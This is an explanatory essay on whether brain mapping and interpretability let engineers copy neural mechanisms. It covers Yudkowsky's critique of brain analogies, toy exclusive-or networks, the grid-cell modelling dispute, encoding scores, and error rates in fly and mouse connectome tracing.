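# Copying neural mechanisms: what brain mapping and interpretability now allow engineers to do

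## What it means to copy a mechanism

Since the first computers, engineers have wanted machines that can see, walk, find their way home and learn from a few examples, as animals do. Many have taken ideas from the brain, but mostly loosely, by building a device with a feature similar to one in the brain and hoping it would perform similarly. Recently it has become possible to try copying the mechanism itself, meaning the parts of a system, with their connections and interactions, that together produce what the system does. Anatomists have mapped the connections of a few small brains, physiologists record thousands of brain cells at once, and computer scientists can trace some of the steps by which an artificial network reaches its output.

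A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells and sends out a brief electrical pulse when those signals add up to enough. Neurons pass signals to each other at junctions called synapses, where one neuron usually releases a chemical that excites or inhibits the next. A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which, usually with the number of synapses in each connection.

An artificial neural network has units in place of neurons. Each unit multiplies every incoming number x by a weight w, adds up the products and applies a fixed function f to the sum, so its output is f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …). Training adjusts the weights little by little until the outputs are closer to what the trainer wants. In a recurrent network, the units also feed back into one another, forming loops like the many found in brains. If h(t) lists the activity of all the units at time t and x(t) is the input,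 then h(t) = f(W·h(t−1) + U·x(t)), where W and U are tables of weights. Because of this feedback, the network can retain information about an input after the input has gone.

So a unit and a neuron both gather many inputs and send on one output, and there the likeness more or less ends.

### The argument against resemblance

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on AI and its dangers, argued in two 2008 blog posts that a likeness of that sort is worth very little. He rejected the inference that if X resembles Y and Y does P, then X will do P. His main target was the AI builder who expects a program to be intelligent because it is a massively parallel network, like the brain. Both premises can be true and the conclusion false, because things that share one property need not share another. An alchemist who coats lead in yellow glaze gives it the color of gold, but it is still lead. Yudkowsky also pointed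 out that earthworms have neurons, so having neurons can't be what makes people clever.

Yudkowsky's other example was flight. Inventors saw that birds fly by flapping their wings, but the flapping machines they built failed to fly. In his telling, the Wright brothers calculated that their aircraft would fly before it ever did, without referring to birds. The wings hold the aircraft up by pushing air downward as it moves forward. He concluded that someone who knows why a flying machine flies can explain it to a person who has never seen a bird, and he asked whether AI builders can likewise explain how their network will produce intelligence without pointing to a brain. He made the same point about an abacus, which is closer to the problem of copying a mechanism. A person who did not understand addition could not reliably reproduce an abacus, because they would not know which features of the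 beads matter.

He thought analogies had some use in deciding what to try. In *Failure By Affective Analogy*, another post in the series, he allowed that flapping wings had been "worth trying once". Wilbur Wright wrote in 1900 that buzzards recover their balance by twisting the tips of their wings, and the brothers built a wing that twisted. Unlike the builders of flapping machines, they knew what the motion they copied did.

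Yudkowsky also allowed that if two things match in their internal structure to as many decimal places as anyone cares to check, results about one carry over to the other almost like a proof. For example, two deterministic programs with the same rules and data give the same output. But he added that a single internal difference can invalidate the inference, just as flipping one bit of the input can change a program's entire output.

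In the companion post, Yudkowsky set a much lower standard, that a network be as similar to human brains as human brains are to each other. No two human brains match to many decimal places. They differ in the number of their neurons and in the detail of their synapses, yet nearly all people can talk and tie their shoes. Biologists use the word degeneracy for the fact that different circuits or parameter settings can produce the same behaviour. Because of degeneracy, a copy may survive many small errors, but a model that behaves correctly may also have the wrong parts. Most of the practical difficulty in copying a circuit is finding out which differences matter, and neither of Yudkowsky's standards specifies that.

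### How the argument has aged

Yudkowsky had dismissed the economist Robin Hanson's historical comparisons as surface similarities. Hanson replied that Yudkowsky had missed the abstractions behind them. A similarity that seems superficial to one person may be causal structure to another. Another reader cited the psychologist Dedre Gentner, who ranks similarities by depth. In the shallowest, two things share an attribute, such as being yellow. In deeper ones, they share relations among their parts, and in still deeper ones, relations between those relations, especially causal ones. On this view, "surface" and "deep" are the ends of a scale, and "like the brain" could fall anywhere on it.

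Another reader defended the inference with Occam's razor, the rule that simpler hypotheses deserve more belief. Suppose X has a hundred properties and Y is known to share one of them. The hypothesis that Y shares the other ninety-nine is simpler, and so arguably more likely, than any particular mix of matches and mismatches. But there are 2⁹⁹ − 1 such mixes, and their probabilities add up, so the reader conceded that X and Y are still more likely to be different than identical. Resemblance in one property therefore seems to be only weak evidence of resemblance in the others.

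Neural networks later succeeded, and today's leading AI systems are all neural networks. In 2023 Quintin Pope, an AI alignment researcher, cited this success against Yudkowsky, placing him among the seasoned sceptics who had good theoretical reasons to expect deep learning (the training of networks with many layers) to fail, and who were wrong. Yudkowsky's defenders replied that he had denied only that resembling a brain guarantees success. They said that a network's arrangement and the task it learns also matter. If the network behind GPT-4 were trained only on chess, it would not gain broad competence, however brain-like its units.

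Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, was not satisfied and went back to Yudkowsky's other writing from the time, including the remark "I'm no fan of neurons". In *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, also from 2008, Yudkowsky recounts that when a man asked whether he used neural networks in his AI work, he replied "I think emphatically not".

The defenders are right that nothing in the argument implies networks would fail, though Turner is right that its author plainly did not expect much of them. The networks' success doesn't make the inference sound, because nobody achieved it by making a faithful copy. Pope himself says researchers were looking for learning processes that did well at language, mostly without trying to imitate the brain, and arrived at something with the brain's broad plan: a model of the world that learns by prediction, plus a smaller amount of learning from reward.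 If so, the similarity that mattered was in the learning procedure, and researchers found it by experiment.

Yudkowsky's stronger claim, that a builder needs the right theory first, looks weaker for the same reason. One critic cited the Montgolfier brothers, who could see fabric float above a fire and flew a balloon through repeated building and testing, without a worked-out theory of why it rose. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* also uses the history of flight against the sceptics. It compares a modern optimist, who expects giant neural nets to reach human-level AI because brains are giant neural nets, with an imaginary optimist of the late 1800s, who expects winged machines to fly because birds do. Anyone could have accurately listed important differences between the bird and the machine, yet aircraft were still built. This is a fair argument against using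 the brain's complexity as proof that AI is far off, but it doesn't help anyone judge whether a particular copied part will work.

### Copying without understanding

None of this ruled out the exception for near-identical structure, and one reader of the 2008 posts relied on it. The reader wrote that a simulated bird will fly in a simulated sky if the simulation is faithful enough, so the story of birds and planes is no argument against a sufficiently precise model, and the same should hold for a brain.

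The commenter who replied agreed that a project to run detailed copies of human brains would eventually succeed if its members were willing to disregard ethics and run flawed copies to debug them. It remained open whether such a copy would arrive before an AI that its makers understood. The commenter then asked whether any neural system or circuit had ever reproduced a useful biological function when the researchers had studied the behaviour of the individual neurons very finely but did not understand how the higher level worked. The commenter doubted it, but was "willing to be corrected".

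The challenge is a good one, mainly because somebody could meet it, but it is stricter than it looks. Simulations of animal movement, for instance, come close but don't quite meet it. The Transmitter's *Neuromechanical models deepen our understanding of animal motor control* describes how Örjan Ekeberg and Sten Grillner, in the 1990s, joined model neural circuits to a long body in simulated water and got a swimming lamprey (an eel-shaped fish). The model explained how a chain of rhythm-making circuits could change the animal's speed and heading. Later simulations showed that the flow of the image across the eye is enough for a bee to avoid obstacles and control its landing, and that a fairly simple two-sided hearing circuit is enough for a cricket to walk towards a sound. But the bee and cricket modellers began with a hypothesis about the mechanism and used the simulation to show that it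 would suffice. Their understanding came before the simulation, so these examples don't meet the challenge.

Some people, including Steven Byrnes (2023) in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, doubt that a brain can be copied at any useful scale without understanding how it works. "Uploading" means running a copy of a particular brain on a computer. Byrnes had earlier argued that connectomics, the mapping of neural connections, looks very good from the standpoint of AI risk. He also holds that building brain-inspired AI is far easier than understanding the brain. These views are compatible because an engineer may need to understand only some of what the brain does.

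Valentino Braitenberg, who analysed small nervous systems and designed artificial ones, had a rule of thumb that the roboticist Hans Moravec, writing for Edge, gives as "downhill synthesis and uphill analysis". It means that designing a circuit with a certain behaviour is usually easier than working out how an existing circuit produces it. The rule could be read as favouring copying without understanding, which skips the analysis, but Moravec drew the opposite lesson. He expected other approaches to produce intelligent machines before neural simulation did, partly because people who barely understand a design can do little to modify it. That seems the more serious worry for AI. An exact replica of a fly's steering circuit would steer a fly, but an engineer who wanted it to steer a delivery drone would have to know what to change.

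Yudkowsky wrote that if a chip adds two and two and gets five, its designer can go back and find the mistake, but the builder of a vaguely brain-like network that fails to think has nowhere to look. A careful copier can compare the copy with the original, even without understanding the whole. One reader cited the Blue Brain project, a Swiss effort to simulate brain tissue cell by cell. As the reader described it, the team meant to start with a handful of neurons and check at every step that the simulation responded to stimulation as the living tissue did. Where the two differed, the team could run more tests on the tissue.

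The closest thing so far to a copied neural mechanism is a simulation of the fruit fly's brain that takes its connections from a connectome. Whether it counts as a copy depends on how much its makers had to add to the connectome.

### What "the higher level" means

The challenge depends on what "how the higher level works" means. The usual way to clarify this comes from *Vision* (1982) by David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision. Marr held that an information-processing system needs explaining at three levels: what it computes and why, what steps it follows, and what physical material carries them out.

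Yudkowsky's abacus and chip illustrate the difference. Both add, so they compute the same thing. A person at an abacus adds column by column and carries into the next column. One standard chip design does the same in base two, so the steps match even though the materials differ. Another chip design works out the carries ahead of time, so it gets the same sums by different steps. A program could also look up each sum in a stored table, but it would fail on any sum outside the table.

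Someone who saw only the answers could not tell these apart. Timing would help a little, because on an abacus 9,999 + 1 sends a carry through every column, while 4,444 + 1 sends none. Opening the device and interfering with a carry would help much more. Neuroscientists have roughly the same options with a brain circuit, but there is no designer who can confirm their guess.

Artificial neural networks show that someone can know every part of a system without knowing the steps by which it works. Their makers can read every weight and every unit's activity exactly, which is far more than any connectome offers, but often still cannot explain how the network does what it does. Interpretability research tries to explain an artificial network's behaviour by its internal operations. In *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, Yudkowsky describes a man who thought it wonderful that networks solve problems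 without anyone knowing how. Yudkowsky told him that ignorance of how a network works cannot be what makes it work better, and the later success of networks does not change that.

### Copies and inspirations

With Marr's levels in hand it becomes easier to say what somebody is claiming when they call a system "brain-based".

A **part-for-part copy** is a model that reproduces measured neurons and connections, whether or not anyone understands how they work together. The modeller hopes that copying the parts will also reproduce the steps they carry out. The evidence for such a copy has to start with an account of where each number came from. A connectome gives the connections, but it does not directly give the strength of a synapse or how readily a neuron fires. Each gap leaves a free parameter, a number that nobody measured and that the modeller has to choose or fit. Some modellers fill the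 gaps by task training, which means training the model to perform a task without fitting it to recorded activity. This is legitimate, but the model's success may then be due to the training rather than the wiring. Modellers therefore need to compare it with a model that has null wiring, a scrambled version of the real connections, and gets exactly the same treatment. If the scrambled model does as well, the success can't be attributed to the real wiring. Ablation is a further check, in which researchers remove or silence a part in the animal, do the same in the model, and see whether both lose the same ability.

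An **algorithm copy** is a new system that carries out the same steps as the original circuit with different parts. The Wrights' twisting wing was roughly this, with cloth and wire in place of feathers and muscle. To establish that a system is an algorithm copy, researchers have to show that the original takes those steps, preferably by predicting what goes wrong when one is disturbed, and that the new system takes them too. Showing this for the new system is easy when a programmer wrote the steps by hand, but hard when a network learned the task by itself, because degeneracy allows it to produce the same behaviour through different steps.

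Calling a system loosely inspired by the brain is a weaker claim than calling it a copy. It means only that someone took an idea from the brain, built something and tested whether it worked. The label is not a criticism, since it also fits the units of ordinary neural networks. The builders need no evidence about biology, only a fair test of the finished machine. However, they can't justifiably cite the brain as a reason to expect success, or assume that its other virtues, such as low energy use, came with the borrowed idea. Much confusion comes from systems that began as loose inspiration but are described as copies in press releases.

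How faithfully a copy reproduces a mechanism doesn't determine whether it is useful. AI engineers may have no use for a perfect replica of a worm's swimming circuit, yet benefit greatly from a crude copy of a neural mechanism. To test whether a copied part is useful, an engineer has to compare it with the best conventional alternative that uses the same resources.

The work therefore has a natural order. Researchers first need to decide what counts as a match, since a model can match an animal's behaviour or recorded brain activity for the wrong reasons. Then they map the wiring, turn the map into a running model and compare it with versions whose wiring has been scrambled. Next they look for the algorithm, either in the animal's circuit or in an artificial network that has learned something similar. They need to find it before they can build it into an AI system and measure what it adds.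 A part-for-part copy doesn't require finding the algorithm, and researchers who want only the algorithm can sometimes get it from recordings and experiments without a complete map.

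## What matching behaviour and matching activity can and cannot show

Researchers usually test a model of a neural circuit by comparing its behaviour with the animal's and its internal activity with recordings from the animal's neurons. A failed test means something in the model is wrong, but a model that passes may still work quite differently from the animal's circuit. Two very small networks are enough to show how this can happen.

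### Two networks for exclusive-or

Exclusive-or takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and gives 1 if exactly one of them is 1. A staircase light with a switch on each floor works this way. A single unit that turns on when its weighted sum exceeds a fixed threshold can't compute exclusive-or, because if each input alone turns the unit on, both together will too. A network that computes it therefore needs hidden units between the inputs and the output. In the network used here, every unit gives 1 if its weighted sum is above 0.5, and 0 otherwise.

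One network subtracts AND from OR. Its first hidden unit has weights of 1 and 1, so it is on when at least one input is on (OR). Its second has weights of 0.4 and 0.4, so its total input exceeds the threshold of 0.5 only when both inputs are on (AND). The output unit has a weight of 1 from the OR unit and −1 from the AND unit.

The other network's output unit adds the two hidden units, with a weight of 1 from each. The first hidden unit has weights of 1 and −1, so it is on when the first input is on and the second is off. The second has weights of −1 and 1, so it is on when the second input is on and the first is off.

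| Inputs | Subtracting network: hidden units | Output | Output without the second hidden unit | Adding network: hidden units | Output | Output without the second hidden unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0,1) | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 | **0** |
| (1,0) | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1,1) | 1, 1 | 0 | **1** | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two networks give identical outputs for every possible input, so no test of behaviour can tell them apart, but removing a hidden unit from each can. Without its second hidden unit, the subtracting network gives the wrong output only on (1,1), because nothing cancels the OR unit. Without its own second hidden unit, the adding network gives the wrong output only on (0,1), the case that unit handled. Biologists face the same problem, for example with rival explanations of how flies detect motion, and they can never test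 an animal on every possible input.

Wang (2026), in *Toward a foundational brain model of intelligence*, cites a model that Binz and colleagues built from a large language model and tested on data from more than 100 psychology experiments. On many of the tasks, it did better than the specialised models psychologists had designed for them. People's choices must therefore be regular enough to predict, but the model's success doesn't show how people make them.

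### When several explanations pass

The hand-built networks make removal look more decisive than it usually is, because each hidden unit has one function that no other unit can perform. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each on exclusive-or, then counted the explanations that pass the tests used in interpretability. They ran every possible part of the network on its own and found 85 that computed exclusive-or perfectly. For each part, they then listed the ways of reading its units as logic gates that fitted the activity at every step, and found 535.8 on average.

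They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for exclusive-or and searching the network for units that could represent each algorithm's intermediate results. They tested each assignment of units to intermediate results causally, by changing an intermediate result in the algorithm, making the corresponding change to the units' activity, and checking that the outputs still agreed. They found 159 assignments that passed perfectly, including some for each algorithm.

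Larger networks allowed more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of gate readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of assignments that passed the causal test rose from 8 to 3,700. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced these numbers, up to about four functions. Preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one. Méloux and colleagues accept that large models might differ from these toy networks, but they think somebody would have to show why. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers alone.

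Much of the trouble arises because researchers can decide afterwards which units stand for what. In the hand-built networks, the experimenter knows which unit is the second hidden unit before removing it, and each explanation predicts a particular error. A neuroscientist's test is similarly strong if they name the cells and the expected error in advance, but much weaker if they search thousands of cells for some set that fits.

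### How an encoding score works

Recordings seem to offer a way out, since they reveal something of what happens between input and output. The usual comparison is an encoding score, which measures how well a network's internal activity predicts recorded brain activity. Researchers present the same stimuli, such as photographs, to the animal and to the network. For each recorded neuron they fit a regression,

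ŷ = b₁a₁ + b₂a₂ + … + bₙaₙ,

where a₁ to aₙ are the activities of the network's units for one stimulus and ŷ is the predicted response of the neuron. They choose the weights b to make the squared errors small on most of the stimuli, often with a penalty on large weights. Then they use the same weights to predict the responses to stimuli they had held back, and correlate the predictions with the recordings. Because neurons are noisy, they often compare the result with the best score anyone could expect, estimated for instance from how well one animal's neurons predict another's.

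This test can fail to distinguish the two exclusive-or networks. If a physiologist records a neuron that fires whenever exactly one input is on, and fits the regression on every input pair except (0,0), the fitted weights are 1 and −1 for the subtracting network and 1 and 1 for the adding network. Both networks then predict the neuron perfectly, including on the pair held back, because the regression can give the hidden units whatever weights fit the neuron's activity.

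Even here, the score can still be useful. If a neuron fired only for (0,1), the adding network would score higher, because the subtracting network's hidden units are in the same state for (0,1) and (1,0), and no regression can recover that difference. Encoding scores are therefore better at ruling networks out than at choosing among those that keep the relevant information. Each b is also a free parameter, and predicting a single neuron from a large network uses thousands of them. Testing on held-back stimuli guards against fitting noise, but it doesn't check whether the prediction succeeds for the right reason.

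### The grid-cell dispute

The longest-running dispute over this kind of evidence is about grid cells. Physiologists reported these neurons in 2005 in the entorhinal cortex, a region that sends input to the hippocampus. Each grid cell fires when a rodent stands at any point of a regular triangular lattice across the floor. Grid cells come in groups called modules. Within a module, the lattices have the same spacing and orientation but different positions, and the spacing grows by a factor of about 1.4 from one module to the next. Most researchers think these cells serve path integration, which is tracking one's position by adding up one's movements.

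Cueva and Wei reported in *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks* (2018) that networks trained to navigate from velocity signals developed grid-like units. Banino and colleagues made a similar claim in *Nature* that year. Sorscher, Mel and colleagues later reported hexagonal grid cells in networks whose units could not have negative activity, in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*. If the brain's grid code appears whenever a network learns to navigate, the task would seem to explain the code, and the trained network would look like a good model of the brain circuit.

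In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) trained more than 11,000 networks to track their position in a simulated arena 2.2 metres square. Most learned to do this to within 10 centimetres, but few developed anything like grid cells, even though a network counted as a possible success if a single unit scored above a threshold for hexagonal symmetry. The search also concentrated on settings close to those that had produced grids before.

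Whether grids appeared depended on the target, the output that the network was trained to produce. Grids did not develop in networks trained to give their coordinates, or in networks trained to reproduce artificial place cells that each had a plain bump of activity around its own location. (Real place cells, in the hippocampus, fire at one or several particular places.) Grids appeared when each bump had a ring of suppressed activity around it, in a specific form called a difference of softmaxes. Several earlier papers had described a slightly different formula, but Schaeffer and colleagues found the softmax version in the code.

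A theory proposed by Sorscher and colleagues explains why the ring matters. In this theory, learning favours the wave that carries most of the target's power, which is the one with the largest |p̃(k)|², where p̃(k) is the strength of the wave of spatial frequency k in the target. For a plain bump of width σ, p̃(k) is proportional to exp(−σ²k²/2), which is largest at k = 0, where activity is uniform across the floor. Subtracting a wider bump removes mainly low frequencies. With the right proportions, the peak moves above zero and units develop a regular spacing. If activity can't be negative, the theory predicts three such waves at 60 degrees to one another, which add up to a hexagonal lattice.

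The trainers' choice of target determined the grid spacing, and almost every network developed only one module. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave the artificial place cells several bumps of varied sizes, as real place cells have, the networks navigated just as accurately but the grids disappeared.

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022), in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*, replied that grids had appeared in exactly the cases their theory predicted. That is a reasonable defence of the theory, but it concedes a good deal about the headline claim. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, answered that the theory describes the training targets rather than navigation, since even networks that receive no velocity signal can develop grids when trained on these targets. Sorscher's group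 had also released code that produced square lattices from plain bumps. The critics found that it used a more elaborate network and randomly switched off half the units in one layer during training. When they switched off fewer units, the lattices disappeared but the network navigated just as well.

Navigation does seem to matter, though. In *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, Dorrell and Whittington (2026) reviewed the literature and found that models which only have to encode position efficiently can produce hexagonal units, but their lattices are rotated relative to one another, usually by about 30 degrees, unlike those in real modules. When the model must also update its position from movement, the lattices line up. Sharing one lattice helps with this, because the same step then always leads from one cell in the module to the same next cell, wherever the animal is.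 They know of only two models in which several modules emerge without being built in, and both use a measure of coding quality that doesn't reward further separation of places the code already separates well. They don't regard the need for careful tuning as fatal, since the brain could use those settings. The ringed place cells worry them more, because plain bumps fit real place cells better.

On this evidence, learning to path-integrate is not enough to produce grid cells, though it explains part of their arrangement. More relevant to copying, the review also describes two papers in which Schøyen, Pettersen and colleagues found that standard recurrent networks with grid cells can navigate without them. The networks seem to rely instead on units that respond in parallel bands across the floor, with each set tracking movement along one direction. The grid units are built from these band units.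 In mice, by contrast, deleting a receptor in and around the entorhinal cortex disrupted the grid cells, spared other spatial cells and impaired path integration. The comparison is imperfect because deleting a receptor is not the same as silencing a cell. Still, the trained networks and the brain appear to navigate by different mechanisms even though both have grid cells, and Dorrell and Whittington call the discrepancy unresolved.

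### Why unlike networks score alike

Networks of this family nevertheless had high encoding scores. Nayebi and colleagues reported in 2021 that the networks predicted activity in the mouse's entorhinal cortex nearly as well as other mice's neurons did. Schaeffer and colleagues found this puzzling because the networks had few grid cells and only one module.

They suggested that the score mostly reflects how varied a network's activity is, because units that vary in many independent ways give the regression more signals to combine. A common measure of this variety is the participation ratio, (Σλ)² / Σλ², where each λ is the variance of the activity along one independent direction. If ten directions vary equally, the ratio is 10, and if one direction accounts for nearly all the variance, it is close to 1. (The makers of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, an AI system from 2025, used the same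 measure to argue that their model resembles mouse cortex.) Among the types of network that Nayebi's group had scored, those with higher ratios tended to have higher scores. Schaeffer and colleagues warned that this was only preliminary evidence, but two other groups then found a similar relationship in monkey vision and human hearing.

A direct way to check the scoring method is to score networks against another network whose mechanism is known. Schaeffer and colleagues cite a study by Han, Poggio and Cheung that did this and found that the method was poor at identifying the correct network, even though it was among the candidates. They also cite a theory by Canatar and colleagues in which a network can score well without sharing a mechanism, just because its activity has a suitable spread of variances. High scores probably do reflect shared mechanisms in some cases, but we can't tell which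 from the score alone.

Correlations within the stimuli can also make a match misleading. *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* (Toneva, 2026) describes language models that were trained only on written text but predicted activity in the auditory cortex, including regions that process the basic sounds of speech. Longer written words tend to have more sounds when spoken, so the models' information about word length could stand in for information about sound. When Toneva's group disrupted the word-length information, the models could no longer predict activity in the auditory cortex. This is a good use of ablation because it tests why the predictions succeeded. Toneva adds that the group caught the error only because the auditory cortex is fairly well understood. In a less familiar region, the same correlation might have been mistaken for a discovery.

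### The argument over vision models

Psychologists who study vision, the field where encoding scores have had the most influence, have raised much the same objection. In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2022), Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues argued that the usual benchmarks mostly collect responses to images without varying one property at a time to test a hypothesis. In ordinary photographs, shape and texture go together, so a network that recognises a cat by its fur can predict the activity of a brain that recognises it by its outline. Experimenters have separated the two by making pictures with a cat's outline and an elephant's skin, which people tend to call cats and many standard networks classify as elephants. Bowers and colleagues concluded that good scores had distracted modellers from many psychological findings that the networks did not explain.

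James DiCarlo and colleagues, who use a shared set of tests called Brain-Score, objected that the critics offered no better model and said their community was adding new comparisons between models and people. Tal Golan and colleagues replied that neural networks are a language for stating hypotheses, so a network's failure counts against that network and not against the approach. Both answers have some force. A model that produces a response to any image can be tested in far more ways than a verbal theory, and controlled experiments can become part of a benchmark. But the lack of a better model doesn't make the leading one a copy, and if researchers respond to every failure only with another network, it is hard to say what would count against the approach.

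More recent evidence suggests that better AI does not automatically make better brain models. For years, networks that recognised objects more accurately also tended to predict the visual system better. In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025), Drew Linsley, Pinyuan Feng and Thomas Serre reported that networks' agreement with the visual system had levelled off on three benchmarks, and in some cases had fallen, as the networks reached or passed human accuracy.

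In a 2025 preprint, Tang and colleagues matched each visual area of the brain to the network layer that best fitted its scans. The order of the layers broadly followed the anatomical order of the areas, with a correlation of about 0.6. Wang calls this correlation modest and considers the approach "at best descriptive". He prefers models built from measured connections between brain areas, in which the modeller knows from the start which part represents the primary visual cortex. This solves the problem of matching parts, but the part called primary visual cortex may not work like the real one, so the model's activity still has to be compared with brain recordings.

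Researchers can also train a network on recordings of neural activity. Wang cites a 2025 model of the mouse visual cortex, trained this way, that predicted responses to new types of stimulus. This is harder than predicting responses to familiar types, and a model that can do it can stand in for the animal in some experiments. Wang cautions that such predictions do not yet explain the mechanism.

### What similarity is good for

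The similarities between networks and brains are too common to dismiss as artifacts of regression. Separately trained networks with different designs often represent their inputs in similar ways. Minyoung Huh and colleagues reported in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that larger and more capable models are more alike in which inputs they represent as similar, even when one model learned from images and the other from text. They proposed that the models are converging on a shared representation of the world that produces the data, though the similarity they measured was far from complete.

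If so, we should expect some resemblance to the brain, and it is evidence of what a brain probably represents. Schaeffer and colleagues accept a version of this. They write that any system that learns to find ripe apples in colour photographs will need some internal representation of round red objects, and that it is reasonable to predict one in the brain. They don't expect individual neurons to match, because a large population can spread the same information in many ways, and which one the brain uses depends on such things as energy use and evolutionary history. For someone copying an algorithm, convergence suggests which quantities to look for, but the steps that compute them could still differ, as they do in the exclusive-or networks.

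A network's activity can resemble the brain's even before training. Atlas Kazemian, Eric Elmoznino and Michael Bonner, in *Convolutional architectures are cortex-aligned de novo* (2025), tested untrained networks against recordings from the visual cortex of monkeys and humans. Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, predicted the recordings well if they had very many filters and pooled the filters' outputs over larger and larger patches.

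The same expansion with random filters did little for other kinds of network, or for convolutional networks in which the researchers had disabled key features. The arrangement of the connections therefore seems to contribute to the encoding score, beyond any effect of the variety that random filters add. That is encouraging for anyone who wants to copy wiring. The result also means that a trained network's score is hard to interpret until someone has scored the same network untrained. If the untrained version does nearly as well, training can't be the main reason for the match.

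Toneva wants to increase the similarity deliberately through what she calls brain-tuning, which further trains a finished language model to match brain recordings from people listening to an audiobook or watching a film. She reports that tuned models predict the brain activity of new people hearing new stories, that these predictions rely on more than word length, and that the order of the models' internal processing is closer to the brain's. Her essay describes her own group's work and gives no figures. She says the method is recent and needs more brain data than most single studies provide.

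After brain-tuning, which trains a model to match brain recordings, a high score on similar recordings mainly shows that the training worked. A high score on new people and stories is better evidence, but the model could still be using a different feature of speech that occurs alongside the one the brain uses. Toneva proposes treating the model as biologists treat a mouse or a fruit fly, as a complicated system that nobody designed to test a theory. Researchers would look for the mechanism inside it, disturb that mechanism and see what changes. This would give them a hypothesis about the auditory cortex, which they would still have to test with an experiment on the brain.

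## Mapping the wiring of a brain

In a model built from a connectome, each unit stands for a known neuron, but software has to infer the connections from images of sliced tissue. People correct only some of the software's mistakes, so how far anyone can trust a part-for-part copy depends partly on which mistakes remain.

### Slicing and imaging

A neuron has dendrites, which mainly receive signals, and an axon, a long thin branch that mainly sends them. The finest branches are less than 200 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) wide, and the gap at a synapse is only 10 to 20 nanometres. Ordinary light microscopes can't resolve such detail, so anatomists use electron microscopes. They either cut the tissue into slices and image each one, or scan the top of a block, shave it off and scan the next layer.

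*Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) describes how the MICrONS consortium mapped about a cubic millimetre of one mouse's brain. The mouse first watched film clips while a microscope recorded an estimated 75,909 of its neurons over 14 sessions. The neurons carried a protein that glows more brightly when they are active. A machine then cut the preserved tissue into 27,972 slices, each about 40 nanometres thick. People watched the machine in shifts around the clock for 12 days, ready to stop it at once, because losing several slices in a row would break every axon that crossed the gap. Five electron microscopes took about six months to image the slices and produced 2 petabytes (2 million gigabytes) of data.

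Software then fitted about 95 million images together. Large folds in the slices pushed the tissue out of line and were the main cause of later tracing errors. The images behind the main map of the fly's brain also came out mirror-reversed, which researchers realised only when some of them saw that the cells supplying a lopsided brain structure were on the wrong side. The labels now give the true side, but the images are still reversed, which matters to anyone copying a steering circuit.

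### Tracing the neurons

To trace the cells, a neural network estimates how likely neighbouring points in the images are to lie inside the same cell, and another program joins the pieces of each cell. If the second program fails to attach a branch, the map lacks that branch's synapses, and if it merges pieces of two cells, the map shows connections that don't exist.

Merges badly damaged the raw mouse data. Celii, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *NEURD offers automated proofreading and feature extraction for connectomics*, checked the axons of 122 excitatory neurons against versions that people had corrected by hand. Only 13% of the output synapses that the software had assigned to these neurons were real. Their program, NEURD, cuts off suspicious branches, such as those that double back sharply towards the cell body. It removed 24,430 false synapses and 1,420 true ones, leaving 324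 false and 2,216 true. This raised the share of real synapses to 87% but lost about 40% of the true ones. Celii and colleagues argue that many analyses need only a representative sample of true synapses, but a part-for-part copy would also need the true ones that NEURD removed.

Before this cleaning, more than 10,000 pairs of excitatory neurons appeared to be strongly connected, sharing four or more synapses. About 97% of those pairs were merge errors.

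The software traces dendrites much better than axons. When it assigned an input synapse to a particular neuron in the mouse map, it was right about 99% of the time. Correcting an axon usually takes between 100 and 1,000 edits, and a full-time proofreader can make 400 to 600 axon-extending edits a week. By September 2024 people and programs had made just over a million corrections, but only 1,433 neurons had proofread axons, and some of those axons were still incomplete. Researchers who need clean data can therefore use only a small part of the map. *Spatial continuity of neurons explains non-random network architecture* (2026) measured how often certain neurons in one layer of the cortex connect, using the 189 whose axons and dendrites had both passed proofreading.

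Proofreading of the fly's brain has gone much further. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) describes the FlyWire project's map of one female fly's whole brain. Professional proofreaders, fly researchers and volunteers corrected the tracing, which took an estimated 33 person-years. When proofreaders checked 826 neurons again, the earlier tracing scored 99.2% by volume.

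The proofreaders concentrated on the neurons' main branches and mostly left the fine twigs, where most inputs arrive. The map links 93.7% of the detected sending sites to a proofread neuron, but only 44.7% of the receiving sites. Raising the second figure to 50% would require checking more than 700,000 additional fragments, which Dorkenwald and colleagues consider impractical. They are counting on better images and software instead. They say the map still includes nearly all connections of more than nine synapses.

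### Finding synapses and their signs

A separate program looks for synapses and pairs each sending site with a receiving site. Its precision is the share of reported synapses that are real, and its recall is the share of real synapses it finds. In the mouse map, precision was 96% and recall 89%. Precision was 87% and recall 78% in a newer fly map, which Bates, Phelps and colleagues (2026) describe in *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*.

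Fly researchers commonly count two neurons as connected only if the map shows at least five synapses between them. This threshold limits the harm from false detections, since five of them would rarely fall between the same two cells. *The exponential distance rule-based network model predicts topology* reports that the makers of FlyWire's synapse detector claim about 95% accuracy for connections that meet the threshold.

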